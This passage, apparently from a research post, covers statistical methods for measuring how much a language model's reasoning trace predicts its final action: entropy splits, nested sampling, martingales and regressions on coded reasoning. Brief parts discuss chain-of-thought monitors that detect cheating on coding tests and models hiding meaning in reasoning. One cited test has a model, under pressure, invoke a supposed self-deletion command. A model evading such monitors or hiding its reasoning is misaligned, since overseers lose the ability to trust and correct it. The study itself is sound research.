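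Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. It can therefore rise as a model becomes both more accurate and more consistent. For example, a small model that always gives the same wrong answer on half of the questions and is correct 80% of the time on the rest has an error-incoherence of 0.1/0.6 = 0.17. A larger model that is always correct on the first half and correct 90% of the time on the second has an error-incoherence of 0.05/0.05 = 1, although it departs from its usual answer half as often as the small model.

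Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data for three model families on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two of the families, but the entropy of the answers and three other measures of inconsistency were lower for the largest model in all three.

Hägele and colleagues' paper contains a partial defence. They also asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models for a probability for each option instead of a single letter, and both formats gave similar results. They report similar results with the Brier score too, where the average answer is an ordinary mean, but that version has the same tilt. With two possible answers and a success rate of p, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p). Error-incoherence on that question, which is the variance divided by the error, therefore equals p, so it rises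 as the model gets the question right more often.

Hägele and colleagues don't address the averaging in their replies to critics. The blogger RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the results for model size were mixed at best and that the variable share of the error means little when the error is tiny. In response, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and in a revised summary they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. They stand by the result for reasoning length, which they consider their most robust.

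The averaging problem affects that result less. Models are less accurate on questions that take longer reasoning, which on its own would tend to lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rises. Since the error and the share of it due to variance both increase, the variance must increase too. The variance of the answers also rose with reasoning length on open-ended safety questions, where the researchers measured it directly.

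It is less certain why longer reasoning goes with more variation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, on many questions, short arguments can plausibly support fewer of the options than long arguments can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. Under either explanation, prompts that lead to long reasoning tend to leave more entropy, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which one is right.

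### Choosing prompts for a study of reasoning

To study what reasoning contributes, a researcher needs prompts on which the action varies. The best candidates are contested personal disputes, borderline requests such as those for copyrighted text, and hard questions that the model reasons about at length and gets right about half the time. The action varies much less on clear questions and plainly harmful requests. If the average entropy is 0.06 nats, no code can lower the log loss by more than that, and a baseline built from ten reference runs has a shortfall almost as large.

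Selecting prompts by their results in a small pilot exaggerates their entropy. Suppose 900 prompts have a yes rate of 0.1 and 100 have a yes rate of 0.5, and the researcher keeps those with three to seven yes answers in ten pilot runs. About 152 prompts pass, and 63 of them have the lower rate. Every selected prompt has an estimated entropy of at least 0.61 nats in the pilot, but their true average is 0.54 nats. The researcher should discard the pilot runs and collect new ones for the analysis.

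New runs don't make the selected prompts representative. Codes that predict the action on contested disputes may still add nothing on routine requests, where the prompt almost determines the action. Selecting for high entropy also favours ambiguous wording and responses that are hard to classify, since both raise the measured entropy. The researcher can check for this by rewording some of the selected prompts more clearly and labelling a sample of responses by hand. Raising the temperature would make more prompts usable, but the results would then apply to the model at that temperature rather than at the temperature people normally use.

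Selecting prompts by entropy also excludes rare actions. If a model complies with a dangerous request in 1% of runs, the entropy is only 0.056 nats, which is below any sensible threshold. Collecting 100 compliant runs would take about 10,000 attempts. A developer may care most about those runs, and traces from evenly split dilemmas may reveal little about them.

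## Splitting the remaining entropy between the reasoning and the final draw

On prompt 3 of the running example, the model says yes in half of its runs, so someone who knows only the prompt faces 0.693 nats of uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty usually disappears while the model reasons, because the text comes to favour one action. The rest lasts until the model draws the tokens of its answer. If R is the reasoning trace, the split is

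H(A|X) = I(A;R|X) + H(A|X,R)

The first term on the right is the information about the action that the trace adds to the prompt. The second is the final-draw noise, the uncertainty about the action that remains when both the prompt and the trace are known. The reasoning share is the first term divided by the total. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) uses the same identity to define how useful a chain of reasoning is for answering a mathematics problem.

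The identity follows from the earlier proof for log loss. Take one prompt, and let p(r) be the probability of yes once the model has written trace r. The per-prompt rate p is the average of p(r) over traces. A forecaster who ignores the trace and always forecasts p has an expected loss of H(p(r)) + D(p(r)‖p) on runs with trace r. Over all traces, the same forecaster's expected loss is H(p), because p is the true rate for the prompt. So

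H(p) = E[H(p(r))] + E[D(p(r)‖p)]

The two terms on the right are the final-draw noise and the information from the trace. The variance splits in the same way:

p(1 − p) = E[p(r)(1 − p(r))] + Var(p(r))

Suppose that on prompt 3, half of the traces lead to yes with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05.

| | Entropy (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Given the prompt | 0.693 | 0.2500 |
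| Given the prompt and the trace | 0.199 | 0.0475 |
| Removed by the trace | 0.495 | 0.2025 |
| Reasoning share | 71% | 81% |

The shares differ because log loss penalises the remaining uncertainty more heavily. In the one run in twenty that goes against its trace, the log loss is 3.00 nats, 4.3 times that of a forecaster who ignores the trace, while the Brier score is 0.90, only 3.6 times as high as that forecaster's. In the other nineteen runs, the log loss is 7% of that forecaster's, compared with 1% for the Brier score.

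At a rate of 0.5, the entropy share is never larger than the variance share, but at other rates it can be. On prompt 4, where the rate is 0.9, suppose half of the traces always lead to yes and the other half lead to yes 80% of the time. Knowing the trace then removes 23% of the entropy and 11% of the variance. A reasoning share is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which measure it uses.

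### Sampling several actions from each trace

To estimate the two parts, a researcher samples N reasoning traces for one prompt, then gives the model the prompt with each finished trace and samples only the answer, M times per trace. This requires a model that can continue from a supplied trace, as open-weight models can. The traces carry no information about the action if actions vary as much within each trace as they do overall, and they fully determine the action if each trace always leads to the same one.

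Liu and Zhang (2024), in *A Tutorial on Nested Simulation*, describe the same two-level design in finance, where analysts use it to measure portfolio risk. *Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents Promote Efficient Coding and Metabolic Efficiency* uses a version of it to measure how much information a neuron's spikes carry about its input. It presents a different input in every trial to measure the total entropy, then repeats one "frozen" input to measure the noise. A finished reasoning trace corresponds to the frozen input.

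Let f(i) be the frequency of yes among the M actions drawn from trace i. The average of f(i)(1 − f(i)), multiplied by M/(M − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance within traces; call it w. The sample variance of the frequencies between traces, s², is too large as an estimate of Var(p(r)), because each frequency also contains chance variation from its own M draws. Subtracting w/M removes the excess:

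Var(p(r)) ≈ s² − w/M

In the example with M = 5, s² averages 0.212, and subtracting 0.0475/5 gives the correct 0.2025. *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation* (Sun, Apley and Staum, 2011) showed that an estimator of this type is unbiased under mild conditions.

Drawing more actions from a few traces is a poor substitute for drawing more traces. In the example, the overall frequency from 1,000 actions, 100 from each of 10 traces, is no more precise than the frequency from about 12 independent runs. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of inner draws (here, actions per trace) stays constant as the compute budget grows, and that the extra compute should go to the outer level (here, more traces). But an answer is often only a few tokens long, while a trace may be thousands, so a researcher can usually draw 50 actions per trace with little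 extra compute.

### Why one action per trace is not enough

In an ordinary set of runs, each trace has one action, so M = 1 and the formula for w divides by zero. The variance between traces, s², averages 0.25 on prompt 3 however the variance is split between the reasoning and the final draw.

When all N sampled traces are different, the plug-in method cannot distinguish a model whose traces always settle the action from one whose action is drawn at random in the last step, regardless of the trace. If both models say yes half of the time, their action frequencies are the same, and the method assigns both a reasoning share of 100% because no trace appears with two different actions. Mölter and Goodhill (2020), in *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations*, proved the corresponding result for recordings of many neurons. When every recorded response is distinct,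 the estimated information equals the full entropy of the stimulus, whatever the true relation between stimulus and response.

A code, or a classifier trained on the text, avoids this problem by grouping many traces together. But it keeps only part of the information in each trace, so the entropy it removes on new runs is at best a lower bound on I(A;R|X).

The estimated share is also too high when M is above 1 but still small. The table gives the expected plug-in share on prompt 3 for large N, first for the traces in the example and then for traces that carry no information about the action.

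| Actions per trace | Example traces | Uninformative traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 73.0% | 1.5% |
| True value | 71.4% | 0% |

The cause is the plug-in bias described earlier, here about 1/(2M) per trace. It lowers every within-trace entropy estimate but hardly affects the total, which is estimated from the actions from all the traces, so the information estimate is too high. *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve* gives the same explanation for neural recordings. *Temporal coding of echo spectral shape in the bat auditory cortex* points out that with few trials per stimulus, even a neuron that fires at random appears to respond differently to different stimuli.

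The Miller–Madow correction helps here as well. With ten actions per trace, the plug-in estimate of the final-draw noise in the example is 0.147 nats. Adding 1/(2M) = 0.05 gives 0.197, close to the true 0.199. But as on prompt 1, the correction adds too much where the action never varies. If every trace determined the action, the correction would lower the estimated share due to the reasoning from 100% to 93%.

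Another remedy is to extrapolate entropy estimates from limited samples to unlimited data. *Rate, not selectivity, determines neuronal population coding accuracy in auditory cortex* does this using the approach of Treves and Panzeri, who expanded the bias in powers of one over the sample size in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*. In the example, a straight line through the estimates for M = 5 and M = 10 predicts a noise of 0.177 nats, which removes a little over half of the error. With so few actions per trace, the variance share is safer because its correction is exact on average for both parts.

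### Reading the probability from token scores

When the action is a single token, such as the letter of an option, the researcher can skip the repeated draws and compute p(r) from the option scores given by one pass over the prompt and the trace. This is equivalent to an unlimited M, so the bias in the table disappears. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2022) describe the general principle in *Smooth Nested Simulation* that replacing a random outcome with its exact conditional expectation leaves the mean unchanged and cannot increase the variance.

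The researcher has to apply the same temperature and filters to the scores as the software applies when it draws. If the scores give the favoured action a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1, the probability at temperature 0.7 is 0.985, and the final-draw noise for the same trace falls from 0.199 to 0.077 nats. Many developers also use a top-p filter, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, only the favoured token remains, and the noise is zero.

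In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) used this threshold and a temperature of 0.7 to study how a model's likely answers change along a trace. They call a run a "stochastic miss" if the correct answer was the most likely one at the end of the trace but the model gave another, and a "fragile success" if the model gave the correct answer when another was more likely. In both cases the last draw seems to go against the trace, but because they estimated each set of probabilities from only 16 continuations, some of these cases may come from sampling error in the estimate instead of an unlikely draw.

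Token scores are harder to use when the action takes many tokens. A refusal can begin in hundreds of ways, and an answer that opens politely may still refuse two sentences later, so the researcher has to sample complete answers and classify them. The scores must also come from the model under study. Guo computed entropies from Qwen3-8B's scores on solutions written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B. These entropies measure Qwen3-8B's uncertainty after reading the solutions, which could be quite different from the final-draw noise of the models that wrote them.

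### How the probability moves along a trace

The split also works for part of a trace. Let p(k) be the probability that the run ends in yes, given the prompt and the first k tokens of the trace. This probability averages over everything the model might write next. Then p(0) is the per-prompt rate, and for a trace of n tokens, p(n) is the p(r) used above.

At each point, p(k) equals the average of the possible values of p(k + 1), weighted by the probabilities of the next token. The expected change is therefore zero, whatever the model has written so far. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Since p(k + 1) averages p(k), the cross term in the squared step simplifies and leaves

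E[(p(k + 1) − p(k))²] = E[p(k + 1)²] − E[p(k)²]

When these are added up over the whole trace, all the intermediate terms cancel:

Σ E[(p(k + 1) − p(k))²] = E[p(n)²] − p(0)² = Var(p(n))

The expected squared steps add up to the variance that the trace explains. On prompt 3 they total 0.2025, whether the probability moves in one jump or in a thousand small steps. The final draw then moves the probability from 0.95 or 0.05 to 0 or 1, which adds the remaining 0.0475 of the variance.

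Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate the rule with two coin tosses. The probability of getting two heads starts at 1/4 and moves to 1/2 if the first toss is a head or 0 if it is a tail. After a head, the second toss moves it to 1 or 0. The squared steps add up to 5/16 if the first toss is a head and 1/16 if it is a tail. Their average is 3/16, which equals the starting variance, 1/4 × 3/4. They used the rule to test whether people update their beliefs rationally, and found that forecasters of geopolitical events moved their forecasts about 20% too much. For a language model, the rule holds by definition, because p(k) is the true probability. If measured values break the rule, they either contain sampling error or measure something other than p(k).

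For entropy, the divergence D(p(k + 1)‖p(k)) replaces the squared step, and its expected sum over the steps is I(A;R|X). Entropy falls on average but can rise at a single step. For example, a sentence that introduces doubt may move the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, which raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats.

Squared steps are the better choice for dividing explained variance among the sentences of a trace, because absolute changes have no fixed total. A single step of 0.45 and a hundred back-and-forth steps of 0.045 have the same sum of squares, 0.2025, but their absolute changes add up to 0.45 and 4.5. In the trajectory study, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues add up absolute changes to measure how much a model's answer probabilities move in total.

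Kortukov and colleagues collected the kind of data this split requires. For each prompt, they took ten responses, cut each one after every sentence, and sampled ten continuations from each cut. This takes many samples, since ten responses of 40 sentences each would need 4,000 continuations for a single prompt. They found that sentences in which the model considers one of the options often change the probabilities noticeably, but so do trivial differences in wording, as in the two openings that led to compliance in 70% and 40% of continuations.

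If those were the only two openings and equally common, the first step would have a squared size of 0.15² = 0.0225, or 9% of the prompt's variance. But with ten continuations from each, chance would produce about 0.0125 on average even if the openings made no difference. Subtracting that leaves 0.010, or 4% of the variance.

Sampling error adds up across steps. Each measured step contains the errors of two estimates, so its square is too large on average by twice the variance of one estimate, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) notes in a similar test of language-model agents. With ten continuations per cut and a probability near 0.5, the excess is 0.05 per sentence. After five sentences the total is 0.25, equal to the prompt's entire variance.

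A researcher who only wants the total can avoid this by measuring the average fall in p(1 − p) between the start and the end, applying the M/(M − 1) correction at both points. One trace per prompt is enough if there are many prompts.

### Forcing an early answer

Interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer at once takes less compute. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this after every sentence. For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. How early the answer settles seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, forced answers often matched the final answer from the start on questions that mainly required recall, but on graduate-level science questions their accuracy started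 low and rose gradually.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies actions instead of answers. GPT-OSS 20B had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. At up to 80 points in each reasoning trace, the researchers added a fixed text asking for an immediate move and read the model's scores for the four directions. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. At the last point tested, the highest-scoring move matched the actual one in all 1,276 decisions.

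Okcu and colleagues define commitment as the earliest tested point after which the preferred move never changes again. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace, and the model changed its preferred move six times on average before reaching commitment. A reader can't tell at that point that the model has committed, because the definition depends on what comes later. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed later in 8.9% of cases.

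Some of the rise to 0.92 would occur with any accurate forecast. The eventual action is more often the one that had the higher probability, so its average probability rises as information accumulates. On prompt 3, this average rises from 0.5 before the reasoning to 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 after it.

These figures can't be converted into a reasoning share, because a forced answer shows what the model would do if it stopped reasoning now, while p(k) is the probability of what it will do after it finishes. As in the long multiplication example, a model might always reach the same action when allowed to think but choose at random when forced to answer immediately. The trace would then have no entropy to explain, but the forced probability of that action would still rise as the reasoning progressed. Okcu and colleagues report that moves forced without any reasoning were distributed much less evenly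 over the four directions than moves made after reasoning. If the forced moves had followed p(0), the two distributions would have matched on average.

Their data could provide a better baseline. The grid has only 142 valid states and the model sees only the current state, so there are about nine decisions per prompt on average. The move frequencies in each state would show how much entropy the prompt leaves in the move.

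### Cutting before the stated decision

If a trace ends with "so I will tell my parents", the action is easy to predict from the trace, and the reasoning share is close to 100%. A high share in such a case means only that the model does what it has just announced. At the last point in the grid experiment, there were no mismatches in 1,276 decisions, so the final-draw noise there is probably below 0.02 nats. But many of the traces had already named the move by then, which may largely explain the perfect match.

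In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) shortened reasoning traces for mathematics problems by various methods, gave them back to the model and measured its accuracy. Between a quarter and a half of that accuracy came from places where the trace restated the answer. Once they removed those places, none of the methods for picking important tokens did better than keeping a random block of text.

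The share is therefore informative only if the researcher cuts the trace before the decision appears in it. The share can still be high at such a cut, because the text can favour an action long before the decision appears. Okcu and colleagues identified an explicit commitment in the text of 753 decisions. In nearly all of them, the forced move had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The probability of the eventual move also rose to 0.92 when they used only points before the first mention of a candidate move. But the median first mention came 30% of the way through the trace, so the late points in that analysis come from an unusual minority of traces.

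If each trace is cut just before the sentence that states its decision, the position of the cut can reveal the action. Suppose that 30% of the traces on prompt 3 state the decision in their first sentence, and it is always yes. The rest state it in their second sentence, and it is yes in 20% of all traces and no in 50%. Every trace cut before its first sentence then comes from a run that ended in yes, even though there is no text before the cut.

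Sampling new continuations from each cut hides the known outcome but doesn't correct the split. The probability of yes is 0.5 from the first kind of cut and 0.286 from the second, and their weighted average is 0.35 instead of the prompt's rate of 0.5. The martingale argument fails because the rule for where to cut depends on the next sentence.

Cutting every trace at the same number of tokens avoids this. The researcher can repeat the analysis at several lengths and report each share with the percentage of traces that had already stated a decision. A share of 60% after 500 tokens would be informative if 2% of the traces had stated a decision, but nearly uninformative if 58% had. Traces that state their decision early should stay in the sample, since dropping them would select runs by something related to their outcome.

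### Randomness that the trace records

The trace consists of randomly sampled tokens, so the reasoning share measures how much of the randomness behind the action entered before the cut and was written down. The final draw differs from the earlier ones only in coming after the cut.

Three very different models could all have a reasoning share of 100% on prompt 3. The first draws an opening word that commits it to yes or no, then writes a thousand tokens defending that choice. The second weighs both sides evenly and settles on one just before the cut. The third writes that it will toss a coin, then writes "heads" or "tails". Partial traces can distinguish the first model from the second, because the action's probability jumps at the first token in the first model and near the end in the second. They can't distinguish the second from the third if the coin toss also comes late. Testing whether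 the arguments in the text had any influence requires interventions, such as moving reasoning from one prompt to another.

The split also depends on whether the model explains its answer before or after giving it. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, the verdict came before the explanation, so all of the entropy came from the final draw. If the same models explained first and still gave each verdict as often as before, some of that entropy would probably move into the explanation, but the verdicts would be no more predictable from the prompt.

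Reading the trace before the model acts improves the forecast of its action by the same amount whether the trace contains an argument or the result of a coin toss.

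## Testing whether coded reasoning adds to the per-prompt rate

A code reduces a trace that may run to thousands of words to a single yes or no, so it loses information. On prompt 3 of the running example, half of the traces lead to yes with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05, and knowing the trace removes 0.495 of the 0.693 nats. Suppose a coder finds an appeal to honesty in 80% of the traces that favour yes and in 20% of the others. Half of all traces then have the code, and a run with the code ends in yes with probability

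0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

A run without the code ends in yes with probability 0.23. The entropy of the action is 0.539 nats whether the code is present or absent, so knowing which is the case removes 0.154 nats. That is 22% of the entropy that remains given the prompt alone, and 31% of the information the trace provides about the action.

No code computed from the trace can remove more than the trace does. Writing C for the code, the information that trace and code together carry about the action can be expanded in two ways:

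I(A;R,C|X) = I(A;R|X) + I(A;C|X,R) = I(A;C|X) + I(A;R|X,C)

A coder who has only the prompt and the trace knows nothing else about the final draw. Given the trace, the code therefore adds nothing, and I(A;C|X,R) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so

I(A;C|X) ≤ I(A;R|X)

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds for any number of codes, and even for careless coders, provided they haven't seen the action. A code's information also can't exceed its within-prompt entropy, H(C|X). For example, a code that appears in 95% of the traces on every prompt can remove at most 0.199 nats.

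Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) derive a matching limit on accuracy in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They study monitors, models that read another model's trace to detect something about its output, such as cheating on a coding test. The best monitor is more accurate than the best prompt-only predictor by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the trace adds to the prompt. If I is 0.001 nats, the gain is at most 4.5 percentage points. The limit is loose for larger values of I. For the honesty code, it is 55 points, while the actual gain is 27.

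A trace can also be informative without improving accuracy. In the earlier example for prompt 4, the trace removes 23% of the entropy, but every trace leads to yes at least 80% of the time, so yes is always the best guess and accuracy stays at 90%. Log loss is therefore the better score for testing codes.

### Codes that predict the action only across prompts

The next example has 100 runs on each of the four prompts. The code varies between runs on the same prompt, but within each prompt it is unrelated to the action.

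| Prompt | Runs with the code | Of these, yes | Runs without the code | Of these, yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 (0%) | 90 | 0 (0%) |
| 2 | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| 3 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| 4 | 90 | 81 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| All | 180 | 115 (64%) | 220 | 45 (20%) |

In the pooled data, runs with the code end in yes about three times as often as the others. Knowing the code removes 0.100 of the 0.673 nats of uncertainty left by the base rate alone, and any standard test on the 400 runs would find a highly significant relationship. But on each prompt the rate of yes is the same with and without the code, so the code removes none of the 0.380 nats left once the prompt is known. It predicts the action in the pooled data only because the model mentions honesty more often on the prompts where it usually says yes.

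Pooling can also hide a useful code. If the model mentions honesty mostly on prompts where it usually says no, mentioning honesty could go with a higher chance of yes on every prompt and still seem unrelated to the answer when the prompts are pooled.

### Starting from the reference rate

One way to control for the prompt is a logistic regression that takes each prompt's rate as its starting point. The researcher estimates the rate q(x) from separate reference runs, converts it to log-odds and enters it as an offset, which is a term with its coefficient fixed at 1:

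ln(P(yes)/P(no)) = ln(q(x)/(1 − q(x))) + α + βC

The researcher fits α and β on some prompts and scores the forecasts on the test runs of other prompts. They then measure the gain, which is how much the codes lower the log loss.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds after seeing the code equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how often the code appears in runs that end in yes divided by how often it appears in runs that end in no. *Improving prediction models with new markers* (Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2016) describes the same calculation for adding a new test result to a prostate cancer risk calculator. On prompt 3, the honesty code appears in 77% of the yes runs and 23% of the no runs, a ratio of 3.35. The odds of yes therefore rise from 1 to 3.35 when the code is present, which gives the probability of 0.77.

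If the code had the same two frequencies on prompt 4, it would move the forecast from 0.9 to 0.97 when present and to 0.73 when absent. It would remove only 0.057 nats of entropy, compared with 0.154 on prompt 3, because less entropy remains once the prompt is known. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, also found in simulations of medical models that a new marker added less when the model was already more accurate. Gains in nats are therefore hard to compare between sets of prompts unless the researcher also reports how much entropy remained given the prompt alone.

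The baseline and the model with codes should differ only in the codes, so if one has a free intercept or slope, the other should too. Nieboer and colleagues measured a calibration slope of about 0.77 when they applied the cancer calculator to new patients, which means its predictions were too extreme. Refitting the slope while adding the marker brought the average slope to 0.96. Rates from a few reference runs can also be too extreme. If only the model with codes can correct them, the improvement from that correction will be attributed to the codes.

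Limiting the number of codes also helps. In Nieboer and colleagues' simulations with 100 patients in the marker sample, the methods that estimated many coefficients overfitted. A study with 16 codes and few prompts could overfit too.

A single α works poorly when a code is much more common on some prompts than on others. If the model mentions honesty in 95% of traces on one prompt, finding the code there provides little information, but its absence could be very informative. The researcher can correct for most of this by subtracting the code's frequency in that prompt's reference runs from C.

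The offset design keeps every prompt, although those with rates near 0 or 1 contribute little. It needs smoothed rates because a raw frequency of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. Its main weakness is error in the estimated rates, because a code that only identifies the prompt can correct part of that error and produce a false gain. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most common when the control's reliability was moderate, which would mean that improving a poor measure can increase them. But *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* attributes a similar pattern to an artefact, so more reference runs should steadily shrink the false gain.

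The researcher can measure the false gain by shuffling the codes among the runs on each prompt and repeating the whole analysis. Shuffling keeps each code's frequency on every prompt but removes its connection with any run's action, so any remaining gain must come from identifying prompts or from overfitting. If the real codes lower the log loss by 0.030 nats and a thousand shuffles lower it by 0.025 on average, the codes carry little information about the run.

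### Comparing runs on the same prompt

Conditional logistic regression, a method from medical statistics, needs no reference runs because the prompt's rate cancels out of the calculation. Each prompt has its own intercept:

ln(P(yes)/P(no)) = α(x) + βC

The researcher takes the number of yes runs on each prompt as given and asks which runs they were. In the simplest case, a prompt has one yes run and one no run, and only one of the two has the code. The probability that the coded run is the one that ended in yes is then

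e^β/(1 + e^β)

whatever the rate of yes on that prompt. With more runs, each possible set of yes runs gets a weight of e^β raised to the number of coded runs in it. The likelihood is the weight of the actual set divided by the total weight of all sets of the same size, a formula that *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* gives for repeated measurements on the same person.

Suppose we pick one yes run and one no run at random from prompt 3. The probability that only the yes run has the honesty code is 0.77² = 0.593, and the probability that only the no run has it is 0.23² = 0.053. The first case is 11.2 times as likely as the second, so β = ln 11.2 = 2.42. The offset regression gives the same β in this example. For the code in the table above, the two cases are equally likely on every prompt, so β is 0.

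An ordinary logistic regression with an indicator variable for each prompt works when each prompt has many runs. With few runs, the estimated intercepts are so noisy that they distort β. In the extreme case of one yes run and one no run per prompt, ordinary regression doubles β, which squares the odds ratio, so the honesty code would appear to multiply the odds of yes by about 126 instead of 11.2.

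Kuo, Duan and Grady (2018), in *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?*, argue that researchers use the conditional method more often than they need to. In their simulations of patients matched with healthy people of similar age, an ordinary regression that included age usually did as well. It underestimated the effect by more than 5% only when exposed and unexposed people differed in age by 20 years on average. Their argument depends on loose matching, in which a patient could be paired with many other people without much change in the result, but runs on one prompt are matched much more tightly. Even a reworded version of the question is a doubtful substitute, because Blandfort and colleagues found that short cues shifted choice rates considerably.

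The conditional method discards every prompt on which all runs ended in the same action, because there is then nothing to learn from which runs ended in yes. Prompts where every trace has the code, or none does, also provide no information. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* describes the same exclusions for hospitals in a medical trial. In the running example, prompt 1 always drops out, and with ten runs per prompt, prompt 4 drops out 35% of the time.

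The method produces an odds ratio. It never estimates a prompt's intercept, so it can't forecast an individual run. To calculate how many nats of entropy the code removes, the researcher has to combine β with estimated rates, and estimating those rates requires reference runs, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

Both regressions assume that a code shifts the decision in the same direction on every prompt, which is often false for values. An appeal to honesty supports yes when the question is whether to confess and no when it is whether to make up an excuse, so the two effects could cancel and leave β near 0. One solution is to define the code relative to the options, for example as "cites a value that supports yes". *DailyDilemmas* lists the values for each action, which makes this straightforward for its questions.

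### Balancing the actions within each prompt

The researcher can also build the control into the test set by choosing equal numbers of positive and negative cases from each prompt. Someone who knows only the prompt is then right half the time, and any higher accuracy must come from the trace. Ivanova and colleagues used this design in several tests. In one, a classifier predicts whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. In another, it predicts whether Gemma 3 27B, after being told repeatedly that its answers are wrong, will use a command that supposedly deletes it. For every prompt, the numbers of positive and negative cases differ by at most one.

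A balanced test measures how well codes separate the two actions when both are equally common, which is rare in practice. On a balanced sample from prompt 4, the honesty code would remove 0.154 nats, almost three times the 0.057 it removes from ordinary runs. But the likelihood ratio is the same in both samples, so the researcher can recover the smaller figure by multiplying the ratio by the prompt's real odds.

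The design discards surplus runs of the more common action and drops prompts where the other action is too rare. If each prompt has 200 runs and needs 15 of each action, a prompt where either action has a rate below about 7.5% will usually be dropped.

All runs on a prompt should go together in either the training set or the test set. If a prompt has 30 balanced runs, 15 for each action, and 29 of them are in the training set, the remaining run must have the action that appears only 14 times there. This is another form of the leave-one-out leak.

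| Design | What it estimates | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Offset regression | Log-loss gain over the reference rate | No prompts |
| Conditional regression | Odds ratio of the code within prompts | Prompts with only one action, or on which the code never varies |
| Balanced test set | Accuracy when both actions are equally common | Prompts where one action is too rare, and surplus runs on the rest |

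The offset regression is the best choice when the researcher can collect enough reference runs, because it is the only method that gives a gain in nats over all prompts. The conditional method suits existing data with only a few runs per prompt. It can also be used to check the offset result, since error in the rates can't affect the conditional method.

### What a small gain can mean

Suppose that the true rates have a log loss of 0.380 nats and that a predictor with both rates and codes has 0.350 on new runs. The codes then carry at least 0.030 nats about the action. By the earlier proof for log loss, no predictor that uses the prompt and the codes can have an expected loss below H(A|X,C). So

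gain ≤ H(A|X) − H(A|X,C) = I(A;C|X) ≤ I(A;R|X)

The gain on new runs is therefore a lower bound on the information in the codes, apart from sampling error. If the baseline is estimated, the researcher should first subtract its shortfall from the gain. This shortfall is about 0.005 nats with 100 reference runs per prompt.

In *Conditional probing* (2021), such a gain measures the new information that a chosen family of classifiers can use. The method compares two classifiers that both receive the baseline. The first also receives a constant, such as a string of zeros, and the second receives the new data instead. The paper contrasts this with training one classifier on the baseline alone and another on the new data alone. That second comparison would be misleading for codes, because a code could carry information about each run and still remove less entropy by itself than the rates do. In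 the four-prompt example, the rates alone remove 0.293 nats of the total entropy.

Because the gain is only a lower bound, a result near zero could mean that the traces contain no information about the action, that the codes miss it, or that the classifier combines the codes badly. For example, if every trace on the sibling question mentioned both honesty and loyalty, and the model always followed the one it mentioned last, codes for the presence of each value would carry no information about the action, but a code for their order would predict it perfectly.

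Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's shortfall into an information gap, which is its failure to predict what the model will do after a given trace, and an elicitation error, which is its failure to judge whether that output has the property in question. They expect the elicitation error to be larger for current models, which have little ability to hide meaning in their reasoning. If the model under study serves as its own monitor, the information gap disappears by construction.

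To interpret a small gain from the codes, the researcher can estimate I(A;R|X) by sampling several actions from each trace, as in the previous section. If the traces reduce uncertainty about the action by only 0.02 nats, no set of codes could have done much better. If the traces reduce it by 0.5 nats and the codes by almost none, either the codes omit useful information or the classifier fails to use it.

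### Coder error

Random coding errors make a code less informative. If the coder in the honesty example mislabels 15% of traces in each direction, the code appears in 71% of the traces that favour yes and 29% of the others, and the entropy it removes falls by about half, from 0.154 to 0.073 nats.

Errors of about this size are realistic. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* compared its judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human annotation on a subset of traces. The judge found 86% of the rationales that the humans had marked, and 84.5% of the labels it assigned were correct. Double-coding a sample of traces measures how consistent the coders are, but it doesn't reveal biases they share.

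Coding errors that depend on the prompt distort comparisons between prompts more than comparisons within a prompt. A coder who reads a question about lying may see honesty in every trace that follows, which produces the pattern in the table above. The three designs remove most of this effect.

### Coders who see the decision

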